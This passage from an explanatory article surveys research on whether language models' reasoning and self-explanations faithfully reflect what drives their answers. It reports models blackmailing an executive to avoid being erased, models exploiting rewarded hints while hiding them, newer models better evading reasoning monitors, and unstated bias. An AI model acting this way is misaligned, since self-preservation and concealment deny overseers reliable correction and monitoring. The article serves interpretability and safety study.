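They used this method on a well-known test of AI safety. A model plays an assistant that reads a fictional company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to erase it. Some models respond with blackmail, and their reasoning may contain sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". In four open-weight reasoning models, these apparent confessions of motive disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them barely affected the decision. Their importance was between 0.001 and 0.003. In the museum example, 0.003 would correspond to a fall from 80% yes to about 77%. Sentences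 in which the models planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

All kinds of sentence had about the same importance under the simpler measure, so the difference appeared only once the researchers stopped the model from repeating itself. Macar and colleagues call the self-preservation result a null finding and do not claim it settles whether such a motive exists. The emails stayed in the prompt throughout, and removing a sentence about survival would not remove a motive that acted through the model's activations without appearing in the text.

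The researchers also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or copied from other texts had almost no effect on the final decision. Similar sentences that the model had produced at that point worked much better, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely. Tests that insert sentences the model did not write may therefore underestimate how much it depends on its reasoning.

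Resampling also shows when a simple count overstates a sentence's effect. In another of their experiments, 99% of the texts containing "Therefore, the answer is no" led to a no, but the sentence had a tiny effect because earlier sentences had already determined the answer. But the method takes a lot of computation. At 100 continuations per sentence, a text of 50 sentences requires 5,000, so Macar and colleagues consider it more suitable for later analysis than for live monitoring.

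### Planting a hint

Another way to test a model's reasoning is to add an influence to the prompt and see whether it appears in the reasoning. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts in which the correct option in every solved example was A, or in which the user suggested an answer. Both changes shifted the models' answers, but neither appeared in the reasoning. The researchers also found reasoning that justified answers biased against certain demographic groups while leaving out the bias.

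Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, repeated both tests with an assistant built on the same base model as Claude 1.3. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of step-by-step reasoning fell by 21.3 percentage points, and the researchers never saw the assistant give the suggestion as a reason. Making A the correct option in every example lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. Turpin and colleagues measured a drop of 4.7 points, but with a different model and different questions.

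Reasoning models often leave out what influenced their answers, even though they write much longer texts. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 with six kinds of hint, including suggested answers, visual patterns and metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes the results. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. The researchers also trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, in settings where exploiting a hint earned the reward. The models learned to use the hints but acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

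Young tested the same kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. A model's training and family predicted this rate better than its size did. The rates vary too much between models for the low figures from 2025 to apply to all reasoning models, or for the high ones from 2026 to show that the problem has gone away.

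The rate also depends on which text is searched and how acknowledgments are classified. A keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the thinking texts, which models write before their reply, but in only 28.6% of the replies. Young takes the gap as a sign that models recognize the influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that the reply is a summary and omits many things. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. Young sampled at temperature 0, which normally produces the same text each time, so his results can't show how often a model would mention the hint over repeated attempts.

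OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A commentary by thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as finding that a later version is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

Researchers disagree about what it proves when a reasoning text omits a hint. Suppose the visitor adds that a brother thinks the museum is open, and the share of yes replies rises from 59% to 85%, although no reasoning text mentions the brother. The texts are clearly incomplete, since nothing in them accounts for the 26-point increase. But the remark may have led the model to focus on the tourist district more often, and that consideration may then really have determined the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns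 against searching for keywords, because a text can mention the hint even if the hint did not affect the reasoning.

### How an unmentioned hint acts

Macar and colleagues tested this possibility. They asked a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions 100 times each, with and without a hint that a professor supposedly favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a reasoning text that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the professor.

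They then moved the beginning of each text into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue from there 100 times. The more of the text they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, so the hint had not acted only when the model chose its final answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it.

In the mixture formula, the hint mainly changed $p(r|x)$, the probability of the model writing each text, and the texts then influenced the answer. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. With a hint, the word "Wait", which often signals that a model is reconsidering, appeared 30% less often. They consider the reasoning genuine but biased, partly because such hints fail to change the model's answer more than 80% of the time. A model that only wrote excuses for the suggested answer would presumably follow it more often. The text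 may therefore contain no single false statement for a monitor to find.

Their study of job applications shows what a single text can miss. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT position, with identical résumés under names typical of Black or White women or men. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such decisions. The researchers generated 500 reasoning texts for each combination of résumé and name, grouped similar sentences, and measured how much each group changed the chance of an interview:

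$$\text{Effect}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{s_i \in C}\left[p(\text{yes} \mid r_{1\ldots i}) - p(\text{yes} \mid r_{1\ldots i-1})\right]$$

Here $C$ is a group of similar sentences and $r_{1\ldots i}$ is the text up to and including sentence $s_i$. For example, sentences that described the candidate as overqualified pushed strongly toward a rejection.

Earlier research had found the largest differences between Black women and White men. Sentences that appeared more often for one of these groups tended to push decisions about that group in the direction of the known bias, although the correlation was weak (0.25). A separate statistical analysis estimated that differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the names' effect on average, and the result was significant for five of the eight résumés.

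If the model wrote "overqualified" more often after one name than after another, each rejection could still state a reason that had affected the decision. The bias would be visible only in how often the model gave that reason for each name, so nobody could detect it by reading one text. Likewise, in the museum example, a single chain of thought is one draw from the mixture, and the 59% depends on all the chains in that mixture.

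### Answering separate sub-questions

An irrelevant remark can influence every sentence of an assistant's reasoning, and one remedy is to keep the remark away from most of that reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried this by having the assistant divide a question into smaller ones and answer each in a new conversation. To decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the assistant asks when each band formed, gets 1996 and 2004, and then answers the original question with both answers in its prompt.

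For the museum, one sub-question might be how common Monday closures are. If the visitor has mentioned a brother's opinion, a model that reasons in one continuous text has that opinion in its context for every sentence, while a fresh conversation about Monday closures doesn't include it. Answering sub-questions separately could also make the model use its steps more, because a later sub-question often states the answer to an earlier one, and the final answer usually follows clearly from the sub-questions and their answers.

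The protection is incomplete because the assistant still receives the whole prompt when it writes the sub-questions and the final answer. The brother's opinion could therefore affect which sub-questions it writes or lead it to disregard their answers.

The researchers compared three methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The cutting score is higher if the model needs more of its reasoning to reach its final answer. The last column averages the results of the test with suggested answers and the test in which A was always correct.

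| Method | Correct answers | Cutting score | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Change in accuracy with a biased prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6% | −11.3 |
| Sub-questions in one conversation | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7% | −16.0 |
| Sub-questions in separate conversations | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6% | −3.6 |

Using separate conversations scored best on all three measures of faithfulness but was 4.2 percentage points less accurate than step-by-step reasoning. It was still slightly more accurate than answering directly after seeing solved examples (79.7%).

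The middle row helps separate the effect of isolation from that of the question-and-answer format. Most of the increased sensitivity to mistakes came from the format alone. The format alone did not help against biased prompts. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 29.1 points with sub-questions in one conversation and by 9.2 points with sub-questions in separate conversations.

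A model that depends more on its steps is also more likely to follow a wrong one. Sometimes the assistant wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original prompt, and kept repeating them without getting a useful answer. In other cases the answers supported several options, and the model picked one without explaining why. The method also doesn't show how the assistant arrived at 1996. It divides one unexplained answer into several smaller ones, which are easier to check. The experiment used a single model from 2023, so the size of the trade-off may be different today.

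Young describes a more restrictive method by Lyu and colleagues, in which a model translates the question into a computer program and running the program produces the answer. The answer then has to follow from the written steps, but the method only works for questions that can be expressed as code. Other researchers have trained models to reason more faithfully. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cautions that such training improves whichever measure it targets, but the gains may not carry over to other measures.

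### Explaining every token

A 2023 experiment divided an answer into the smallest possible steps, with a separate explanation for every token. It used two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and the newer GPT-4. At each step, text-davinci-003 computed the probabilities of the next token. Instead of sampling from them, the software passed the five most probable tokens to GPT-4, which wrote an explanation of which one to use and then chose it. The software added that token to the text and repeated the process.

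This made generation 100 to 1,000 times slower and more expensive, and the output was often worse than either model could produce alone. Many of GPT-4's explanations were poorly reasoned, but they did predict its choices. The author found no case in which GPT-4 argued for one token and picked another, though this was based on a few demonstrations, not a systematic test.

The author also tried using the method to counter the bias toward option A. The original prompts were too long and had to be shortened, and text-davinci-003 then made a different mistake, writing the wrong day while calculating a date. GPT-4 chose the right day from the list. The author expected GPT-4 to be less susceptible to the pattern because it would be unlikely to justify a choice by writing that earlier answers had all been A. For the same reason, it would probably miss a pattern that did point to the correct answer.

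GPT-4's explanations are about its own choices, not the probabilities it received. Suppose text-davinci-003 puts 59% on yes and 41% on no for the museum. Each time, GPT-4 might write that a museum in a tourist district is probably open, and choose yes. The combined system would then answer yes 100% of the time. The explanation would fit that result but give no reason why text-davinci-003 had put 59% on yes, or why those five tokens were on the list and not others. Each explanation is also a short reasoning text followed by an answer, so testing whether GPT-4 relied on it would require cutting, editing or resampling that text too.

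## Whether the stated reasons are the ones that mattered

People often ask a model for its reasons after it has answered. The museum model might write that it answered yes mostly because of the tourist district and a little because of the school holidays. This explanation can't have caused the answer because it came afterward, so cutting or editing it would reveal nothing about the answer. Researchers need other evidence to tell whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

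### Faithful, plausible and useful for prediction

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gives the usual definition of a faithful explanation, which is one that accurately represents the model's reasoning. Nobody can check this directly because nobody has a correct explanation to compare it with, so researchers test for consequences that a faithful explanation should have.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems, or how closely it resembles human reasoning. It depends on the reader. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that technical terms may convince a layperson while a doctor notices that the reasoning is wrong. They also cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

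Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, the observer sees a question and the explanation and predicts the model's answer. This can be too easy, since an explanation that begins "tourist districts stay lively all week" gives the answer away. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees the original question, answer and explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a changed version of the question.

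An explanation can have some of the three properties without the others. An unfaithful explanation can be plausible and still predict well, as in the earlier example of museums that were both famous and in tourist districts.

A faithful explanation can still be of little use for prediction. "The district mattered" might be true but too vague to show what the model would answer about another museum. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) therefore treat simulatability as a requirement for explanations that are both faithful and complete, where a complete explanation covers all of the model's behaviour.

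### Changing a concept in the question

One way to test the stated reasons is to change something in the question and see whether the answers change. In *Walk the Talk?*, Katie Matton and colleagues turn this into a score. They first measure how much each concept in a question affects the model's answers:

$$\text{CE}(x,C) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{c' \in V} D_{\text{KL}}\left[p(Y|x_{c \to c'})\,\|\,p(Y|x)\right]$$

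Here $x$ is the question, $C$ is a concept with value $c$, and $V$ is the set of other values it could have. The formula averages the KL divergence between the answer distributions after and before each change. The researchers then measure how often the model's explanations cite the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two measures across the concepts in the question, so it is high if the explanations cite influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely.

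For the museum question, with 59% yes replies originally, the (fictional) results might be:

| Change to the question | Yes replies afterwards | Effect of the concept | Explanations that cite the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday becomes Thursday | 90% | 0.24 | 10% |
| No mention of the tourist district | 30% | 0.17 | 95% |
| No mention of the school holidays | 53% | 0.01 | 60% |

The score would be −0.38, mainly because the explanations rarely cite the day, which has the largest effect. If 90% of them cited it, the score would rise to 0.91.

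Matton and colleagues tested three models that are now old. They used 30 deliberately ambiguous questions about two people, from a benchmark for social bias, and 30 questions from medical licensing exams. GPT-4o identified the concepts and wrote the changed questions, and each model answered every question 50 times. Because 50 replies give only a rough estimate, they pooled information across questions with a statistical model that assumes similar concepts have effects of similar size. The table shows the average scores, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

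| Model | Questions about two people | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models. The results for single questions are more informative because they show which influences the explanations left out. In one example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing job. It chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man in 74% of 100 replies. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' sexes, it chose the woman, now the older candidate, in 70%. Its explanations cited skills and age, but never gender.

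Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that it could not tell, and its explanations cited the ambiguity of what the men were doing. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who was asking for help. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on its answers but appeared in none of the explanations, while their tasks had an effect of 0.03 and appeared in all of them. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the model not to choose when a question involves social identity. Refusing to choose may have been sensible, but the explanations gave at best an incomplete reason for it.

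Explanations for the medical questions had similar omissions. One question was about the long-term treatment of a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but the model's explanations never cited it. They always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

These scores varied with the type of question, which agrees with an earlier result. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) found that whether models' behaviour was consistent with their own explanations depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation.

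A concept-change test can show that something influenced the answers and that the explanations left it out. It is less reliable for showing that something did not matter. If the museum prompt mentioned both a tourist district and several large hotels nearby, removing either one might change nothing because the other would still suggest tourism. Both would then seem unimportant, although removing them together might change most replies to no. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once. The score also ignores how much weight an explanation gives to each reason, so "Mostly the district, a little the holidays" counts as one mention of each.

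### Planting known preferences

To test whether a model can report how much each factor matters, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences with known weights. They invented 100 agents, each of whom makes one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, including ceiling height and floor area. Each attribute has a random weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100, and the agent picks the option with the higher total

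$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and two condos are otherwise equal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first scores 0.9 for height and 0.5 for area, and the second scores 0.6 and 0.1. Their totals are 52 and 44, so Macbeth picks the first.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each agent, without including the agents' attribute weights in the training data. The researchers had the models make 50 new choices for each agent and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. In separate conversations, the models considered further choices for the same agents but reported only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The table shows the correlations between these sets of weights.

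| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights behind the model's choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights behind the choices and weights the model reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights behind the choices and weights reported by the same model before training | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The models had learned the preferences well and could report them moderately well. They could not have relied on common sense, since Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and the untrained models' reports were almost unrelated to the weights. They also could not have worked out the weights by rereading their choices, which were in other conversations.

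With a correlation of 0.54, the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the estimated ones, so a model that reported "mostly the ceiling height" could easily be wrong about a particular agent. Some of the mismatch may come from error in the estimated weights, since 50 choices are not many for working out five of them. For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite from studies of people is about 0.80.

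The models also chose for 100 new agents whose preferences the researchers had not planted. The correlations between the weights the models used and the weights they reported were 0.46 and 0.40. This test is closer to ordinary use but is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model might report its weights correctly by describing what most people would want.

The experiment is a limited test of faithfulness. Plunkett and colleagues note that training a model to choose in a certain way may also have taught it to describe itself that way, without the model examining anything when it reports. The estimated weights summarise the model's choices, and a network could make the same choices without computing a weighted sum. The reported weights would then describe its behaviour correctly but not its calculation. The results also concern general preferences, whereas the visitor wants to know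 why the model gave one particular answer.

### Predicting the answer to a related question

Simulatability tests can cover an explanation of a single answer. Mayne and colleagues had models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. A second model, the observer, then had to predict the first model's answer about a similar patient. It did this once with only the original question and answer, and once with the explanation as well. The score, which they call the normalized simulatability gain, is

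$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the observer's accuracy with or without the explanation. It is 1 if the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 if they don't help, and negative if they make the predictions worse.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five different models as observers. Explanations helped for all 18, with gains from 11.0% for Qwen3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, they raised the observers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 34.7%. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models had higher gains, but the commercial models showed no such trend.

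The averages include cases where all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. These made up about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call such explanations highly misleading, even if the observers would also have been wrong without them. In the breast cancer data, these cases were 1.83 times as common when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy, which suggests that the models had trouble explaining how they used this factor. In the income data, differences in race, sex or age did not make such cases more common.

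### Why the result changed between 2023 and 2026

An earlier test of this kind, ALMANACS, found no consistent benefit from explanations. Mills and colleagues had GPT-4 predict how two small models would answer a question, given their answers to ten similar questions. GPT-4 did this with and without explanations of those ten answers. For one type of explanation, the models were shown each question with their own answer and asked to explain their reasoning step by step.

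| | Mills and colleagues | Mayne and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Invented yes/no scenarios on 12 topics related to AI safety | Predictions from six sets of records about people, and moral dilemmas |
| Models explained | Two, with 3 and 7 billion parameters | 18, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro |
| What the observer sees | Ten other questions with answers, with or without explanations | One question with its answer, with or without an explanation |
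| Related inputs | New combinations of phrases, some of them absent from the examples | Mostly real cases that differ in one or two features |
| Measure | KL divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities of yes (lower is better) | Share of answers predicted correctly, turned into a normalized gain |
| Result | 0.10 with and without explanations for one model; 0.10 with and 0.08 without for the other | Gains of 11% to 37% |

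GPT-4 could use a good explanation. When Mills and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple formula, a rough description of the formula reduced the divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. Ten people who made the same kind of predictions for one of the small models also showed no clear overall benefit from its explanations.

Improvements in models can't fully explain the different results, because Qwen3 0.6B, which is smaller than either of the 2023 models, still had a positive gain. The amount of other information the observer has probably matters too. Ten examples already show a lot about how a model answers a certain kind of question, so explanations add less than they do when the observer has seen only one answer.

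The related inputs were also harder in ALMANACS. Mills and colleagues chose the scenarios where it was hardest to generalize from known answers to new ones, and the test questions included unfamiliar phrases. In the later experiments, the gain for Qwen3 32B fell as the related cases became less similar to the original. A related question can also test something the explanation was not meant to cover. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1. If the next question compares a pea with a dollar bill, the observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

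The gains also seem to depend on the topic. Average gains ranged from 42.8% for diabetes predictions to 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. On the social-bias benchmark that Matton and colleagues used, the gains were 9.4% for Qwen3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. ALMANACS consisted largely of such questions, including moral dilemmas and hiring decisions.

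Finally, the two measures differ, and an explanation could improve accuracy without bringing the observer's estimate closer to the answer distribution. If the model would answer yes 59% of the time and an explanation moves the observer's estimate from 45% to 75%, a yes/no prediction becomes correct, but the estimated probability is now 16 points off instead of 14. Neither paper changes all these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

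Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, provide separate evidence that the set-up matters. They asked a group of people and two language models, one stronger than the other, to predict other models' answers to yes/no questions about facts. Explanations written after the answer raised the weaker model's accuracy by 31.5 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by 15.6. The stronger model gained less because it already predicted more answers correctly without explanations. The size of the gain also depended on how the researchers changed the questions, even though the explanations stayed the same.

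An explanation can also help an observer predict a model's answers to factual questions without revealing anything about the model. Mills and colleagues give the example of a short calculus lesson, which could help an observer predict answers to calculus questions because the model often gets them right. To avoid this problem, they used only questions with no objectively correct answer.

### Three objections to faithfulness tests

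Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the usual faithfulness tests are unsuitable for language models, partly because the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations, so a change in the answer may be due to chance. If the museum model answers yes once and then no after someone deletes the school holidays, this is weak evidence that the holidays mattered, because 41% of its replies were no before the deletion.

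The solution is to repeat the queries, as Matton and colleagues did. Mayne and colleagues sampled only one answer per question in their main test, but they checked how much this mattered by calculating the score of a perfect observer, one who always predicts the model's most common answer. For Qwen3 32B, this observer would have a gain of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% they measured, and for Gemma 3 27B the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Random variation therefore accounts for some of the failures, but not most of them. A faithful explanation of an answer that could have gone either way should also mention that it could have, but Mayne and colleagues never saw a model do so.

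Another objection is that asking for an explanation may change the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that such requests affect how accurately models answer. A test of the explanations then applies only to the answers given with them, not to the answers the model gives when asked the question alone. The same limit applies to the prompt that asks for the museum's schedule first.

Asking a model to explain its answer before it gives one can change the answer, an effect that can be measured by sampling with and without the request. A request made after the model has answered can't change that answer, but the model can read the answer and invent reasons for it. Plunkett and colleagues avoided both problems by keeping choices and reports in separate conversations, though this meant that the reports were not about particular choices. Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether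 the answer or the explanation came first, so the explanations that came first could have influenced the answers.

One objection to changing the input is that models can react to details that should not matter, such as a missing comma, so a changed answer need not mean that the changed concept was important. An edited question may also be so unnatural that the model refuses to answer. And a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. For example, models sometimes still classify the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses it.

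Rewording the question without changing its meaning is a useful control for the problem of irrelevant details. If rewording moves the share of yes replies by 5 points, a fall of 6 points after deleting the school holidays is weak evidence that they mattered, while a fall of 30 points after deleting the district is strong evidence that it did. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) set similar thresholds in *Would this change your answer?*. They sample 30 replies for each version of a prompt and count a change in the prompt as having an effect only if it shifts how often a behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the shift is at most 15.

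One of their cases shows that a detail that looks irrelevant can be the real cause. Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program with a function that picks random numbers. In 26 of 30 replies, it said the function returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The program called the function's two inputs "max" and "min", although they did not work as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies. The names make no difference to what the program does, but a faithful explanation of the error would have to mention them.

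Using real cases reduces the problem of unnatural inputs. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method from *Walk the Talk?* to breast cancer records, some of the edited records were medically inconsistent, so they compared real patients from the dataset instead. But real patients often differ in more than one way, which makes it harder to identify the feature that changed the answer.

The test can still work if a model relies on what it learned in training. Suppose the model's explanation cites the words "tourist district" as the reason it answered yes, but the model answers yes just as often without them. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that such a result can count as evidence against the explanation. The exception is a prompt with several clues that are each enough for a yes, such as the district and the hotels. The tester would then have to remove all of them.

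These objections are good reasons to design the tests more carefully, but they don't show that testing is pointless. Herrewijnen and colleagues also encourage further research on faithfulness, and warn that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They suggest that, in the meantime, people treat explanations as arguments to evaluate. A doctor could ask a model to list the evidence for and against several diagnoses, then check it against the patient's records. This can be useful even if that evidence didn't determine the model's own answer, but it wouldn't help someone find out whether the model was biased.

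### Good predictions from a wrong explanation

An explanation can score well on simulatability and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Suppose the museum model answers yes whenever the prompt contains the word "busy", but its explanation falsely cites the tourist district as the deciding factor. An observer has to predict the model's answers to 100 related questions. In 90 of them, the museum is either in a busy tourist district or in a quiet area without tourists. In the other 10, it is in a quiet tourist district or a busy area without tourists. Without the explanation, the observer gets 70 right. With it, the observer predicts yes for every tourist district and gets 90 right. That removes 20 of the 30 errors, a normalized gain of 67%, which is almost twice the highest average among the models Mayne and colleagues tested.

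Their own data contain evidence that real explanations can help observers without describing the model's process. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer, but had no access to that process, helped almost as much as the model's own. These explanations might still have been roughly correct if different models weigh the same factors in similar ways, but most of the gain evidently doesn't require a model to examine itself.

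Part of the gain may also come from correcting the observers' tendency to predict that the answer would change when it did not. Without explanations, they often made this mistake. For one observer, gpt-oss-20b, explanations reduced the error rate in such cases from 35.4% to 18.2%. A faithful explanation would help by showing which differences were unimportant, but an explanation that only made the original answer sound well founded might also persuade the observer to expect the same answer again.

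A concept-change test would expose the false explanation in the "busy" example. Changing "a busy tourist district" to "a quiet tourist district" would turn every yes into a no, while changing it to "a busy industrial district" would have no effect. The same method could separate paired features in other simulatability tests, but only if someone thought of the right alternative. If nobody suspected the word "busy", it might appear alongside "tourist district" in every version of the question.

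Even a correct account of which concepts matter doesn't explain how they affect the answer. The museum model might associate tourist districts directly with the word "yes", or it might first infer that the museum probably opens daily and answer on that basis. Removing the district could lower the share of yes replies by the same amount in both cases. The explanation "mostly the tourist district" would be true either way, but "I assumed that it opens every day because it is in a tourist district" would be true only if the model had made that inference. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately restrict their explanations to claims about behaviour that they can test by changing the prompt. Someone could test whether the model had inferred a daily schedule by looking for that inference in its activations, suppressing it and checking whether the answer changes.

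## Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

A model can explain itself correctly without examining itself. Anyone would guess that a museum in a tourist district is more likely to open on Mondays, and the museum model may cite the district because it makes the same guess. In tests by Mayne and colleagues, explanations from other models helped observers almost as much as a model's own. To show self-knowledge, a model has to report something about itself that an outsider with the same evidence could not. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. For example, a person can tell that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, but other people have to infer it from what the person does.

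### What an outsider could guess

A model's temperature seems like a good test of self-knowledge because the setting isn't in the prompt. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model reported its own temperature. The reports followed the style of the text the model had generated, whatever the actual setting was. Another model, given the same prompt and text, inferred the temperature at least as accurately.

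Researchers disagree about whether a report like this counts as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition that does not require immediate access to one's own states. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues for a stricter definition, which requires the model's method to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model that infers its temperature by reading its own text does not meet the stricter definition.

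*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also favours the stricter definition. In one experiment, the researchers injected a concept into a model's internal states. They counted a report as introspective only if the model detected the concept before mentioning it, because afterwards it could have learned about the concept from its own words.

The difference matters most when a model behaves unexpectedly, like the earlier museum model that responds to the word "busy". Both an outsider and the model itself would wrongly point to the tourist district if they relied on general knowledge about museums.

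### Predicting its own replies

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, compared models with outsiders directly. They asked a model to predict its behaviour in a hypothetical situation. For example, they asked what the second character of its reply would be if someone gave it the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and asked for the next country. In a separate conversation, they gave it the list and asked for the next country. If it replied "Togo", the correct prediction was "o". They asked about a property of the reply because a model could otherwise ignore the hypothetical and just name a country. The model had to make its prediction without writing out any reasoning.

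Researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. The tests used kinds of task not in the training data. If the predictions came only from the examples, the two models should have predicted the first model's behaviour about equally well.

| Model to predict | Its own predictions before training | Its own predictions after training | Predictions by the other model after training |
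|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other one did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. However, GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

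In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where GPT-4o's replies had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

The ability was narrow. Even after training, the models got about half of the predictions about themselves wrong. They struggled to predict the third word of a reply or the name of the main character in a story they would write, and they could not detect biases toward particular opinions in their own answers. The training also did not consistently improve their results on tests of self-knowledge that were less like the training tasks.

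The comparison may also have put the outside models at a disadvantage. In *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers confirmed that the outside models had received the same questions as the models predicting themselves. A question about "your response" was therefore misleading for an outside model, which had to answer about another model's response. The researchers assumed that enough training would remove the problem but had not tested this.

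### Running the question again

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models predict their own behavior by simulating it. Given a sentence that begins "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and then work out that the second letter is "u". It would do both in the single pass through the network that produces its prediction.

Commenters in the LessWrong thread objected that this needs no self-knowledge. Training may have taught the model to read "What would be the third letter of your response?" as "What is the third letter of the answer?". It would then work out its usual answer and take the third letter, so its predictions would match its own answers better than another model's could. The researchers agreed that the words "if you were asked" might not matter, but replied that the model still reports a fact about itself that another model failed to learn from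 thousands of examples.

Both sides can be right, because they have different requirements for introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) distinguishes privileged access from second-order computation, meaning a computation about another computation. Self-simulation provides privileged access, since an outsider can't recover the simulated reply from the prompt, but it doesn't require second-order computation. The model takes a letter from its simulated reply, "Fuji", without representing how it arrived at that reply.

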